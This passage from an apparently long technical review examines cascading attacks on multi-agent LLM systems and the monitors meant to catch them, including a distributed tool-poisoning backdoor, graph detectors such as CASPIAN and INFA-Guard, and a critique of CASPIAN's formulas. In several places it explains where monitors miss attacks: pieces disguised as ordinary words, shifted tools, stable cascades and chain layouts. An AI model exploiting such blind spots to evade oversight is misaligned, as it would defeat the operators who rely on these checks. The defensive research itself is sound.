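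A monitor affects γ in this formula, because Wu and colleagues count a session as recovered when somebody quarantines or resets it. Suppose each infected session makes one handoff per turn, recipients adopt the plan 55% of the time, and sessions never correct themselves. If the monitor stops a session after one turn on average, R₀ is 0.55 and an outbreak reaches about 2.2 sessions. If it takes five turns, R₀ is 2.75. R₀ reaches 1 when the monitor takes 1/0.55, or about 1.8, turns. Halving the number of handoffs per turn would double that limit, so an operator can compensate for a slow monitor by restricting which sessions may pass work to each other.

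### Spread and recovery remain mostly unmeasured

The 55% in that example is one model's rate of harm on the half-finished jobs that Wu and colleagues handed over. They warn against inferring R₀ from such a result, which covers only a single handoff. They list the contact rate, the recovery rate and R₀ as quantities that still need measuring in an instrumented group of agents, so the epidemic account is not yet based on a measured epidemic.

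It does show why recovery is difficult to measure. In a further test, Wu and colleagues handed over only about 25%, 50% or 75% of the half-finished job. One model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, caused no harm in 60 runs with these partial jobs, compared with a harm rate of 85% when it received the whole half-finished job. But it never finished the task safely in those 60 runs either. It ran out of time in 22, and the other 38 ended without a resolution. Counting every harmless outcome as a recovery would therefore have given a recovery rate of 100%.

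The second model, GLM-5.3-flash, caused harm in 5%, 20% and 5% of runs as its share of the job grew, and in 40% when it received the whole job. All six harmful outcomes on partial jobs came from the 22 runs where the cut left a complete tool call in place. The other 38 runs broke off in the middle of reasoning or text and caused no harm. Wu and colleagues treat this pattern as exploratory because they didn't vary the type of cut independently of the length.

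The harm jumped when the history contained an action that was ready to execute, rather than growing in step with the amount of bad history. If this pattern holds, a monitor that waits for a steady rise might have nothing to measure until the last piece arrives, even if the attack took many turns to prepare.

### Catching an attack while the run continues

Fernandez Arias and colleagues studied warning time in the most detail. They recorded when each of the four pieces of the distributed backdoor reached the agents, which ran on five open models with 3 to 35 billion parameters. The three helpers searched a database of employees, projects and salaries in one tool environment, and looked up weather, news and places in the other.

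In 1,101 of the 2,082 runs, the agents received no piece of the attacker's program, either because the tools were clean or because the agents didn't call a poisoned one. In another 553, they received pieces, but the program didn't assemble or didn't execute. The attack succeeded in the remaining 428. Among the runs in which agents received pieces, the success rate ranged from 14.5% to 72.1% depending on the model.

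The detector is an ordinary classifier that reads simple statistics of the run so far, such as how random the characters in the tool outputs look. After each step, it estimates the probability that the run is unsafe, and it raises an alarm the first time the estimate exceeds a threshold. It flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left in the run. Since runs average 14 steps, the alarm typically came at the beginning. The false-alarm rate was 1.1% on runs without any piece of an attack.

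In under 1% of the attacks it detected, the detector raised an alarm before the first piece arrived, so it reacts to attacks rather than predicting them. Venkatesh and colleagues similarly found no useful sign before an injection.

The false-alarm rate looks far worse over all safe runs, at 27.6%. Fernandez Arias and colleagues label a run as safe whenever the program didn't execute, so this group includes the 553 failed attacks. The two rates imply that the detector flagged about 80% of them. Most operators would want an alarm about poisoned tools whether or not the attack was going to work. Still, the figure shows that the detector can identify the pieces of an attack but not whether they will form a working program.

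Training on unfinished runs mattered a great deal. An earlier version of the detector, trained only on complete runs, flagged nearly as many of the successful attacks (99.1%), but typically at step 8, with five steps left. Raising its threshold reduced false alarms but delayed detection. At the strictest setting, its false-alarm rate over all safe runs fell from 10.5% to 2.5%, and it caught 86.0% of the attacks with three steps left.

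### When one observation is enough

A detector that reads the run so far has more information than one that reads only the current tool output. Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested how much this helps by comparing the two at the same false alarm rate, about 1% on runs without pieces. They made the comparison for both the conspicuous pieces and the ones rewritten as ordinary words, with and without the length of the outputs.

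| Form of the pieces | Detector can use length | Current output only | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous text | Yes | 100% | 99.3% |
| Conspicuous text | No | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary words | Yes | 77.8% | 65.2% |
| Ordinary words | No | 30.4% | 44.4% |

When the text is conspicuous, the first piece reveals the attack and the other three add little. When the text looks ordinary but still makes the output longer, the narrow detector does better, because one long output stands out more by itself than among many normal ones. The same dilution weakens a sum of scores when few messages carry a sign of the attack. The history helps overall only when length is hidden too, because then no single output is conspicuous and the detector has to rely on fainter signs from several steps.

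Even then, the benefit depends on the environment. In the database environment, reading the run so far worked better than reading only the current observation on all five models, but in the other environment it worked worse on four of the five. Fernandez Arias and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a detector that reads the history should compare it with one that reads only the current observation. Without that comparison, the 99.5% would look like proof that the history matters.

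The warning also depends on which tools the detector was trained on. One version, which relied on the content of the outputs, was trained on the weather and news tools and tested on the database. It still ranked attacks above safe runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its threshold was wrong for the new tool and it caught almost no attacks. A company that changed its tools could lose its early warning without noticing, because it could easily take the lack of alarms to mean there were no attacks.

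### Where the time to act comes from

The twelve steps are useful to the attacker only because the outside component assembles the program from the agents' memory after the run. In the threat model of Fernandez Arias and colleagues, the attacker controls that component but not the monitor or the gate, which can keep the agents' memory from reaching the component. As long as the gate blocks the memory, an alarm at the last step works as well as one at the first.

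The rewritten pieces show how much depends on the gate. Without the length cue, the version of the detector trained on complete runs still flagged 98.6% of the successful attacks before the end of the run, but typically ten steps after the first piece had arrived. It flagged only 22.3% before the fourth and last piece. If the program had run as soon as it was complete, more than three quarters of the attacks would have beaten the alarm. With the gate, nearly all the alarms still count as being in time. (A language model fine-tuned on the raw text typically raised the alarm as soon as the first piece arrived, so better detectors can win back some of the delay.)

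Fernandez Arias and colleagues calculated the available time from recorded runs and didn't test whether an automatic abort would work. The attack also isn't strictly a cascade, because the tools plant its four pieces and no agent infects another. The twelve steps therefore can't be compared with the doubling of affected agents, since an attack that spreads would infect more agents during those steps.

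The purchasing company could create its own gate by holding all payments in a queue until the run has ended and the monitor has approved it. Even a single-turn attack would then leave time to act, because the payment, which is the irreversible step, would come later. Honest suppliers would wait a little longer for their money. The queue would have to be outside the agents' control, and it would protect only the actions that pass through it, so the false note would remain in memory.

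### Stopping too early

The detector for the distributed backdoor learned from hundreds of examples of the attack. A company without such examples might have a general-purpose model watch each run and decide when to stop it. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in this role on 1,139 simulated traces. Each trace follows a single agent, so the benchmark covers slow build-up but not spread between agents.

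The monitoring model reads a trace one turn at a time and, after each turn, either continues or interrupts. Each trace has two marked turns. One contains the first observable sign of danger, such as a notice that certain files are critical assets. The other is the trigger, beyond which the harm is irreversible, such as a command to delete those files without confirmation. An interruption is perfect if it comes at or after the first sign but before the trigger, and the model names the right kind of risk.

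The best model, GPT-4o, managed this in 40.74% of the traces, and the average was 28.22%. Late interruptions were rare, at 0.44% on average, while early ones, before the first sign, made up 46.61%. Models that judge unfinished traces therefore seem to stop runs in which nothing has gone wrong yet, whereas the message filters let most attacks through.

Sun and colleagues count a case as on time if it was neither early nor late, which may include runs that the monitor never stopped. The low rate of late interruptions therefore doesn't prove that the models rarely miss a danger. All the traces lead to a hazard, so there is no false-alarm rate for entirely safe runs. GPT-4o placed the initial marks, which a second model and human reviewers then checked, and this could favour GPT-4o's own timing. The models are no longer current, and newer ones may have better timing.

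Sun and colleagues suspected that models react to alarming words instead of following events, so they replaced words such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones and reran the test. This moved 115 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's interruptions from too early into the right period, but only 27 for the open model QwQ-32B, which had stopped early about as often. The researchers take this as evidence that the closed models follow events better. But Gemini-2.5-Pro had stopped too early on about 732 traces, and replacing the words didn't correct the timing for most of them.

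Other monitors watch for ordinary mistakes. Fernandez Arias and colleagues describe two from 2026, AgentForesight and PrefixGuard, which also score a run before it has finished. AgentForesight is designed for multi-agent systems and raises an alarm at the first decisive error. Both predict whether the task will fail, and they learn from a checker that distinguishes success from failure. In the distributed backdoor, the agents complete the user's task as usual, so such a checker would mark the run as a success. AgentLAB, which Venkatesh and colleagues cite on gradual cascades, is a benchmark of how well LLM agents resist slow attacks.

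*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) presents TACIT, a monitor for tool-using agents. TACIT reads a language model's internal state after the model has processed a trace, which recovers information that the model's verdict loses. In one test, each pair of traces had identical messages and actions and differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. The outputs of three existing safety models identified the unsafe trace no better than chance, but rankings based on the same models' internal states were correct for up to 94% of pairs.

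TACIT takes about 40 milliseconds per trace, fast enough to run after every step. But Jiao and Anderson trained and tested it on complete traces of single agents, so its accuracy on unfinished traces is unknown. The backdoor detector gave about seven steps less warning when trained only on complete runs, and TACIT could have the same weakness.

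## Can a cascade be seen in who influences whom?

In the purchasing company, the validator's message reads the same whether the validator phoned the supplier or only read the researcher's note. In the second case, the message depends entirely on the researcher, and a monitor could look for that dependence instead of suspicious text.

Graph-based detectors treat the agents as a network and look for an agent that stands out from the rest. Venkatesh and colleagues' detector, CASPIAN, estimates how strongly each agent affects every other and looks for a change in the network as a whole. In their own comparison on AutoGen, CASPIAN caught 87% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, while the best graph-based detector caught 65%. It is less clear why CASPIAN does so well, because several of its published formulas can't work as described.

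### Looking for the odd agent out

A graph consists of nodes connected by edges. Here, the nodes are the agents and the edges are the links along which they send messages. The detectors compare texts by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents each agent by an embedding of everything it has said so far, and each link by an embedding of the messages sent along it. A graph neural network combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents it hears from, then estimates the probability that the agent is an attacker. The researchers trained the network on runs in which they had made certain agents spread misinformation, so they knew which agents were attackers. After each round of dialogue, the system cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags.

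The network was trained on groups of eight agents but also worked on larger ones. In a group of 65, it reduced the share of agents giving wrong or harmful answers after three rounds from 51% to 12%. But Wang and colleagues point out that some agents have already been compromised by the time it identifies an attacker.

A company may have no labelled attacks to learn from. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a detector on normal runs only. For each agent, the detector takes the embedding of the agent's reply, the average embedding of the agents it is linked to, and the average embedding across the whole system. To imitate attacks, *BlindGuard* shifts some reply embeddings in random directions. The detector learns to place normal agents close together and the altered ones far away. In use, it gives the highest anomaly score to the agent least like the others.

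This helps against unfamiliar attacks. G-Safeguard ranked attackers above honest agents with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 on one kind of memory attack, but only 0.60 to 0.64 when it had been trained on prompt injection instead. BlindGuard scored 0.73 to 0.79 on the same attack. These AUROCs compare agents within a system, so they don't show how well either detector separates attacked runs from benign ones. The experiments compromised exactly three agents, and the detector always flagged the three with the highest scores, so it would also flag three honest agents in a healthy system.

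Looking for the odd one out can also flag an honest agent once a false claim has spread. Suppose two agents' replies have a similarity of 0.9 if they give the same account number and 0.5 if they don't. If one agent in five gives the false number, its average similarity to the others is 0.5, against 0.8 for each honest agent, so it stands out. If four agents give the false number, the honest one averages 0.5 and stands out instead. BlindGuard's learned scores are more complicated, but they could reverse in the same way. Timing therefore matters, and Miao and colleagues intend the detector to run after the agents' first replies, before those replies spread.

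*GUARDIAN* (Zhou and Wang, 2025) adds time by representing the collaboration as a series of graphs. Its model also learns without labelled attacks. It compresses the graphs, then reconstructs the agents' attributes and the links between them. It flags the agents and links it reconstructs poorly as anomalies, so it can detect an unusual exchange between two agents that both look normal. The model trains incrementally, so a slow attack might become part of what counts as normal, as with the moving budget baseline.

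### Separating attackers from the agents they persuade

Cutting off an attacker doesn't help the agents it has already persuaded. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls these agents infected. Nobody controls them directly, but their answers were right at first and are now wrong. In the paper's tests, leaving infected agents alone increased the attack success rate after three rounds by 11% for memory attacks and 30% for tool attacks, compared with a defence that dealt with both attackers and infected agents.

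The INFA-Guard detector takes as input each agent's latest reply, the change from its previous reply, and the average of its replies so far, along with the same three measures for the messages on each link. The change matters because an infected agent moves from one position to another. The detector is trained on labelled runs and estimates separately how likely each agent is to be an attacker and how likely it is to be infected. The system then replaces suspected attackers and uses a language model to clean up the replies of infected agents.

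INFA-Guard also uses the fact that an infection has to come from somewhere. During training, each agent adds a penalty of

P(infected) × (1 − highest P(attacker) among its neighbours)² × (1 − highest P(infected) among its neighbours)².

If the detector gives an agent a 0.8 probability of being infected, but the highest probabilities among its neighbours are 0.1 for being an attacker and 0.2 for being infected, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 × 0.64, or 0.41. If one neighbour instead has a 0.9 probability of being an attacker, the penalty falls to 0.005. The detector thus learns not to report an infection that has no apparent source.

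With agents running on GPT-4o-mini, tool attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time after three rounds without a defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. On mathematical problems, where attacks rarely succeeded even without a defence, the success rate was 6.7% with either defence.

But the penalty could make detection worse when the infection comes from storage. If the validator reads a false note that has been in shared memory since March, the agents it currently talks to may all look normal, and the detector has learned to rate infection as less likely in such cases. The other graph-based detectors have a similar limitation. Venkatesh and colleagues criticise G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and GUARDIAN for working mostly on a single channel. A tampered document or note becomes visible to such a detector when it changes what an agent writes to others, and that change may look ordinary.

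### How CASPIAN estimates influence

CASPIAN starts from a different question. Does knowing what the researcher did help predict what the validator does, beyond what the validator's own past already predicts? Information theory has a measure for this, called conditional transfer entropy. CASPIAN uses a simplified version:

influence of agent i on agent j = I(u ; v | h).

In this formula, u describes what agent i sent to j during the turn, v describes j's current behaviour, and h summarises j's earlier behaviour. The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means that CASPIAN accounts for h first.

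CASPIAN predicts v from h, subtracts the prediction from v, and measures how strongly the remainder depends on u. If the validator confirms every order in the same words, its history predicts the next confirmation, so CASPIAN attributes none of it to the researcher. If the validator suddenly drops its usual check whenever the researcher has filed a note, only the note predicts the change.

In the simplest case, when each signal is a single normally distributed number, the score is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ (rho) is the correlation that remains between u and v after accounting for the history. A remaining correlation of 0.2 gives a score of 0.02, and one of 0.6 gives 0.22. CASPIAN uses an approximation of this kind for longer lists of numbers and updates it every turn. The extra computation takes less than 0.3 seconds per turn and needs no more language model calls.

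CASPIAN estimates how much agents influence each other through each of four channels: messages, memory, tools and execution. This produces one influence matrix per channel, in which the entry in row i and column j is the estimated influence of agent i on agent j. CASPIAN then normalizes the four matrices and adds them into one matrix, A.

A busy agent would have large entries throughout its row, whether or not anything was wrong. To correct for this, CASPIAN divides each entry by a measure of how active both agents are:

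Ã(i, j) = A(i, j) / √(rᵢ × cⱼ + ε).

The number rᵢ is the strength of agent i's outgoing influence, cⱼ is the strength of agent j's incoming influence, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

### From a matrix to an alarm

CASPIAN summarises the normalized matrix by its two largest singular values. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix transmits a particular pattern of activity. The largest, λ₁ (lambda), belongs to the pattern with the greatest overall effect, and the second largest, λ₂, belongs to the strongest pattern that has no overlap with the first. If only one agent influences the others, λ₂ is zero. If two agents influence separate parts of the system equally strongly, λ₂ equals λ₁.

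Suppose that λ₁ rises from 0.90 to 1.00 between two turns and λ₂ rises from 0.30 to 0.55. CASPIAN then calculates:

| Signal | How to calculate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | New λ₁ + λ₂, divided by the old sum | 1.55 / 1.20 = 1.29 |
| Coupling ratio | λ₂ / λ₁ | From 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Gap | 1 − coupling ratio | From 0.67 to 0.45 |
| Gap contraction | Old gap − new gap | 0.22 |
| Relative change in coupling | Change in the ratio, divided by the old ratio | 0.65 |

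Venkatesh and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign that disturbances will die out. They argue that when the gap shrinks, different patterns of influence become coupled and can sustain one another. CASPIAN therefore enters an alert state called WATCH if amplification exceeds 1, the gap has shrunk and λ₁ has risen. All three conditions hold in the example.

An alert alone isn't an alarm, since a burst of legitimate teamwork could also cause one. CASPIAN looks for further evidence with three tests.

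The phase-shift test checks for an abrupt change in who influences whom. It passes if the relative change in coupling is larger than the gap contraction, as in the example, where the relative change is 0.65 and the contraction is 0.22.

The channel test uses an entropy score to measure how evenly influence is spread over the four channels. The test passes if the score is 0.5 or more. If messages carry 60% of the influence, memory 25%, tools 10% and execution 5%, the score is 0.75.

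The weakest-link test checks whether influence can travel through the system. A route's strength is that of its weakest link, and the test passes if the strongest route is at least as strong as a typical link. The typical strength is an average that gives strong links more weight (the sum of the squared strengths divided by the sum of the strengths). Suppose the researcher influences the validator with strength 0.5 and the executor with strength 0.2, while the validator influences the executor with strength 0.5. The route through the validator has a strength of 0.5 and the typical link has 0.45, so the test passes. If the three strengths were 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the same route would have a strength of only 0.2, against a typical 0.72, and the test would fail, as it should when a strong link isn't followed by another.

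CASPIAN declares a single-turn cascade if the first turn of an alert passes the weakest-link test and either the phase-shift test or the channel test. Otherwise it waits for a period that includes the first turn and whose length in turns is 1 divided by the gap, rounded up. A gap of 0.45 gives 2.2, so the period is three turns. CASPIAN declares a multi-turn cascade if the alert conditions hold on at least half of those turns, here two of the three, and at least one of the turns passes the phase-shift or channel test.

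The more tightly coupled the agents are, the longer CASPIAN waits. With a gap of 0.1, it would wait ten turns. The multi-turn rule would respond slowest to the most dangerous cascades, so the single-turn rule has to catch them.

The alert conditions also require the singular values to keep changing. Once a cascade is fully established and these values stay constant, amplification is exactly 1 and the gap no longer contracts. A company that switched CASPIAN on at that point might never get an alarm.

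### Formulas that don't match the results

Taken literally, several of these tests give the same answer whether or not an attack is under way.

The most serious problem concerns λ₁. The natural reading of the normalization is that rᵢ is the sum of row i of the matrix A and cⱼ is the sum of column j. Then, apart from the effect of ε, λ₁ always equals 1. The largest singular value is the highest value that the sum of Ã(i, j) × xᵢ × yⱼ can reach for two lists of numbers x and y whose squares each add up to 1. Since a product of two numbers is never more than half the sum of their squares,

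Σ A(i, j) × (xᵢ/√rᵢ) × (yⱼ/√cⱼ) ≤ ½ Σ A(i, j) × (xᵢ²/rᵢ + yⱼ²/cⱼ) = ½ × (1 + 1) = 1.

The sum reaches 1 when each xᵢ is proportional to √rᵢ and each yⱼ to √cⱼ, so the maximum is exactly 1.

A rise in λ₁ from 0.90 to 1.00, as in the example, would then be impossible. Only tiny effects of ε could satisfy the requirement that λ₁ grow, and the other two alert conditions would both reduce to whether λ₂ has risen. A measure of amplification should also change if every influence in the company doubled, but the normalized matrix would stay the same because the numerator and denominator of each fraction would double together.

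The experiments probably used a different normalization. A version of CASPIAN that relied only on λ₁ had an AUROC of 0.827, which is hard to explain if λ₁ is nearly constant. The strengths rᵢ and cⱼ might, for example, be averages over earlier turns, in which case λ₁ could rise and fall. Venkatesh and colleagues describe the strengths only as "outgoing and incoming influence strengths", which is consistent with this. Their released code should show which normalization they used.

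The phase-shift test has a simpler problem, which is that it can't rule out any alert when the old coupling ratio is below 1. The gap is 1 minus the coupling ratio, so a contraction of the gap equals the rise in the ratio. The test divides that rise by the old ratio to get a relative change, and passes if the relative change is larger than the contraction. Dividing a positive number by a ratio below 1 makes it larger, so the test passes whenever the gap contracts, and an alert already requires a contraction. The test also passes when the gap widens, because the contraction is then negative and the relative change is counted as positive.

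If the phase-shift test always passes during an alert, the channel test has no effect either, since CASPIAN requires only one of the two to pass. But the published results depend on both. Adding the phase-shift signal raised the early detection rate from 0.671 to 0.711, and adding the channel signal raised it to 0.729. Raising the channel test's threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the rate from 0.752 to 0.710. So the program that produced these figures can't have followed the printed rule exactly.

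The weakest-link test is also too easy to pass as printed. It covers all routes up to a maximum length but sets no minimum, so a single link counts as a route. The strongest route is then the strongest link, which is never weaker than an average of all links. In the second example above, the isolated link of 0.9 would pass the test designed to exclude it. The paper refers to an "end-to-end" route, so perhaps the program requires the route to cross the system. Removing the test lowered detection from 0.790 to 0.715, so the test as run must have excluded something.

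The paper's main text requires the alert conditions to hold on at least half of the turns in the waiting period, but it also says that CASPIAN discards the case as soon as the conditions lapse. This second rule would require them to hold on every turn. The algorithm in the appendix supports the first rule, because it counts how many turns qualify only at the end of the period and starts over only if fewer than half do.

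These problems don't invalidate the measured detection rates, but they mean the paper doesn't give the exact rules of the program that produced those rates. Another team implementing the printed formulas would probably get different results.

### What does a small gap mean?

Even with a different normalization, it isn't obvious that a small gap indicates tight coupling. If five agents all influence one another equally, the second singular value is a quarter of the first, which gives a large gap of 0.75. If four agents instead form two pairs that have no contact with each other, the two largest singular values are equal and the gap is zero. By this measure, the two isolated pairs are more tightly coupled than the five agents.

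A chain is just as difficult for CASPIAN. If the researcher influences only the validator, and the validator influences only the executor, with equal strength, the gap is zero before any attack begins. It can't contract further, so CASPIAN could never go on alert. Real systems are rarely strict chains, since agents also share memory and tools. But CASPIAN's early detection was weakest on MetaGPT, which Xie and colleagues classed as a chain. It flagged 63% to 69% of attacks there within five turns, depending on the benchmark and type of attack, compared with 76% to 83% on AutoGen. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the difference to specialised roles, memory reuse and longer interactions, which would also slow a cascade.

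In their experiments, the gap stayed large in benign runs but fell after an attack began. It fell by 59% when the attack worked through messages, 74% when it worked through tools and memory, and 85% when several agents failed together. These results support using the gap as a warning sign in the tested systems, but they don't show that it shrinks because the agents have become synchronized. A company with a different arrangement of agents should measure its own gap during normal operation.

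### How well CASPIAN performs

Venkatesh and colleagues compared CASPIAN with three of the four graph-based detectors on the same attacks they used for the message filters. They didn't include INFA-Guard.

| Detector | Detection at 5% false alarms: AutoGen | Early detection: AutoGen | AUROC: AutoGen | Detection at 5% false alarms: LLM Debate | AUROC: LLM Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 0.616 | 0.482 | 0.802 | 0.582 | 0.785 |
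| GUARDIAN | 0.632 | 0.498 | 0.818 | 0.598 | 0.796 |
| BlindGuard | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.815 | 0.612 | 0.802 |
| CASPIAN | 0.868 | 0.792 | 0.942 | 0.842 | 0.915 |

Of the 558 attacks on AutoGen, CASPIAN caught about 484 and BlindGuard about 360. The 95% interval for CASPIAN's detection rate is 0.840 to 0.896, far above the upper limit of BlindGuard's, 0.685. The results of the three graph-based detectors are too close to rank. All of them did much better than the message filters, the best of which caught 36%, but none matched the LLM judge that read the full trace.

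Part of CASPIAN's advantage probably comes from its access to more channels. When restricted to messages, it caught an average of 61% of attacks across four frameworks, about the same share as the graph-based detectors caught on the two frameworks in the table. This suggests its way of analysing influence isn't much better than theirs when both have only messages. The graph-based detectors were also designed to pick out bad agents, and the paper doesn't explain how their scores for agents were converted into one score for a whole run. A poor conversion could have made them miss some attacks.

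The LLM Debate figures for CASPIAN are inconsistent with the paper's other results. A separate breakdown by benchmark and type of attack gives detection rates between 0.718 and 0.761, and their average, weighted by the number of attacks, is about 0.74 instead of 0.842. The breakdown's AUROCs are all below 0.9, and another comparison lists 0.875 for what appears to be the same set-up. With a detection rate of 0.74, CASPIAN would still beat BlindGuard, but by 13 percentage points instead of 23. The AutoGen figures match their breakdown.

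To find out which parts of CASPIAN matter, the researchers replaced or removed them one at a time. These are averages over both benchmarks and all four frameworks:

| Version of CASPIAN | AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | Early detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence measured as similarity | 0.748 | 0.534 | 0.575 |
| Influence measured without the agent's history | 0.797 | 0.603 | 0.630 |
| Full conditional transfer entropy | 0.908 | 0.752 | 0.696 |
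| λ₁ only | 0.827 | 0.610 | 0.636 |
| λ₁ and gap contraction | 0.864 | 0.698 | 0.671 |
| The same, plus phase shift | 0.882 | 0.734 | 0.711 |
| The same, plus channel entropy | 0.897 | 0.764 | 0.729 |
| No normalization by activity | 0.871 | 0.670 | 0.705 |
| No weakest-link test | 0.891 | 0.715 | 0.746 |
| Complete | 0.906 | 0.790 | 0.743 |

CASPIAN's detection rate depends most on how it measures influence. Similarity alone catches only 53% of attacks, presumably because agents working on the same task sound alike. Taking each agent's history into account raises detection from 60% to 79%. The validator's agreement is informative only if the monitor knows how the validator normally behaves. The full version of conditional transfer entropy ranks runs about as well as the simplified one but catches fewer attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, which the researchers attribute to noise from brief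 correlations.

The early detection rates need more caution than the other two columns. In five of the ten rows, CASPIAN flags more attacks within five turns than it catches in total at 5% false alarms. This would be impossible with a single threshold, because every early detection would also count toward the total. According to an appendix, the two figures come from different procedures. The detection rate uses the strongest evidence in the completed run, with a threshold set to allow 5% false alarms. The early rate counts alarms from the live rules, and the paper doesn't report how often those rules raise false alarms.

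The live rules set no minimum size for a change, so a rise in λ₁ + λ₂ from 1.200 to 1.201 already counts as amplification. A purchasing company would therefore need to know how many honest orders the rules interrupt before deciding whether catching 74% of attacks early is worth it.

### Finding the agents responsible

After an alarm, the operator needs to know where to intervene. CASPIAN uses the influence matrices it has already calculated to identify an origin, an amplifier and a bridge. The origin is the agent with the most outgoing influence when the alert begins. The other two depend on each agent's total outgoing and incoming influence over the waiting period. The amplifier has the highest ratio of outgoing to incoming influence, and the bridge has the highest product of the two.

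Suppose the following influences hold in the purchasing company. The executor affects the researcher because its payment record stays in memory.

| Agent | Outgoing influence | Incoming influence | Ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.21 |
| Validator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Executor | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.21 |

CASPIAN would correctly identify the researcher as the origin and the validator as the bridge. But it would also identify the researcher as the amplifier, because the ratio is higher for agents that receive little influence, and the agent where an attack enters often receives little from the others.

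To check CASPIAN's answers, Venkatesh and colleagues used the benchmarks' attack descriptions and the execution logs. If several agents qualify for a role, any of them counts as correct. The test covers successful cascades on three frameworks:

| Benchmark and framework | Origin correct | Amplifier correct | Bridge correct | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMAS, AutoGen | 86.0% | 80.7% | 73.4% | 50.9% |
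| TAMAS, CrewAI | 79.4% | 75.6% | 72.5% | 43.5% |
| TAMAS, LLM Debate | 74.3% | 72.2% | 68.0% | 36.4% |
| ACIArena, AutoGen | 83.2% | 77.8% | 71.0% | 45.9% |
| ACIArena, CrewAI | 78.9% | 72.3% | 72.0% | 41.0% |
| ACIArena, LLM Debate | 72.8% | 68.9% | 65.0% | 32.6% |

CASPIAN is best at finding the origin, which is probably the most useful of the three because it leads the operator to the tampered document. Bridges are harder to find because, the researchers explain, they resemble any busy agent in the middle of the network, which also receives and passes on a lot.

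CASPIAN names all three agents correctly in only 33% to 51% of cascades, and these figures may have been calculated rather than counted. In every row, the last column equals the product of the other three, written as a percentage and truncated to one decimal place. For the first row, 0.860 × 0.807 × 0.734 is 0.5094, or 50.9%. One would expect this if errors about the three roles were independent. Such an exact match across six sets of real runs would be surprising, since a confusing run should make all three roles harder to identify. If errors do tend to occur together, the true share is higher. Based on the separate accuracies alone, the first row's share could be between 40% and 73%.

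CASPIAN also reconstructs the routes along which the attack spread. The overlap between its three strongest routes and the true ones ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. It correctly identified the main channel of a route in 80% to 89% of cases. An operator could use the reconstructed routes to decide what to inspect first, but shutting down every agent on them would often stop one that played no part in the attack.

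### Prediction and cause

CASPIAN's influence scores measure prediction, as Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge, although its full title uses the term "causal monitoring". They call one agent influential if its activity precedes and helps explain another's. CASPIAN never changes one agent's behaviour to see whether the other responds.

One agent's messages can predict another's without influencing them, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the researcher and the validator both receive the same bulletin about a price increase and mention it in the same turn. The researcher's message predicts the new price in the validator's message better than the validator's own history does. CASPIAN would count this as influence by the researcher, although the validator would have written the same thing without the researcher's message. Conditioning on the validator's past removes the effect of habits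 and standing instructions that both agents share, but not the effect of a new cause that reaches both at once.

Real influence can also disappear from the scores. If the researcher supplies the same false account number every turn and the validator confirms it every time, the validator's own history soon predicts the next confirmation. The estimated influence therefore falls towards zero, although the validator still depends completely on the researcher.

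Mutual information is symmetric: u predicts v exactly as well as v predicts u, so the formula doesn't establish a direction by itself either. CASPIAN gets the direction from the logs, which record who sent what to whom, and from its choice of whose history to take into account. If a log omits a memory entry that both agents read, no calculation on the remaining entries can recover it.

The results for the origin are somewhat reassuring. The benchmarks specify where the attack enters, so the true origin is known, and CASPIAN's prediction-based scores picked the right agent in 73% to 86% of successful cascades. To check a particular case, the purchasing company could use the test that Yang and colleagues describe and replay the order without the researcher's note. If the validator still confirmed the account, it would have another source for the number, and cutting its link to the researcher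 would not have stopped the payment.

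## How strong is the evidence that single-event checks fall short?

The case against message filters rests largely on a comparison by Venkatesh and colleagues, who took all their attacks from two benchmarks, ACIArena and TAMAS. Another group has since tested its own defences on the same benchmarks, and its results support part of the case. Single-event checks that ignored the agents' roles did almost nothing against ACIArena's attacks. But checks with rules about what each agent may ask for halved the success of those attacks, even though they still read one message at a time. In a separate experiment, a simple permission check stopped harmful actions without having to recognise the compromised agent.

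### What the two benchmarks contain

The ACIArena benchmark tests "agent cascading injection", in which a planted instruction spreads from agent to agent. The agents solve coding and mathematics problems, and the attacks are designed to hijack their instructions, disrupt the task or extract information. The benchmark includes a program that scores how far each attack succeeded. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 ACIArena attacks and 99 benign tasks on 34 configurations of five kinds of multi-agent system.

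TAMAS is closer to office work, with agents that use tools for tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Some attacks plant instructions in the user's request or in a tool's output. In others, an agent impersonates another, several agents collude, or an agent is "Byzantine", a computing term for a participant that may fail or lie in any way. An attack succeeds if the agents run the tool the attacker targeted, or if a judge decides that the attacker got what it wanted. Kachuee and colleagues used 355 attacks and 355 benign cases.

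However, the 558 attack scenarios in the comparison by Venkatesh and colleagues are attempts, and many attacks fail. When Kachuee and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra without any guard, the average attack success score was 24.0% on ACIArena and 7.6% on TAMAS. Venkatesh and colleagues used an earlier model, GPT-5.4. If it resisted attacks equally well, only about 85 of the 558 would have succeeded.

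The comparison's detection rates appear to cover all 558 attacks, successful or not. Some of the attacks that the message filters missed may therefore have failed, and some that CASPIAN caught might have died out on their own. Separate rates for successful attacks would show whether the gap between CASPIAN and the filters is larger or smaller for those attacks.

### From a benchmark to a workplace

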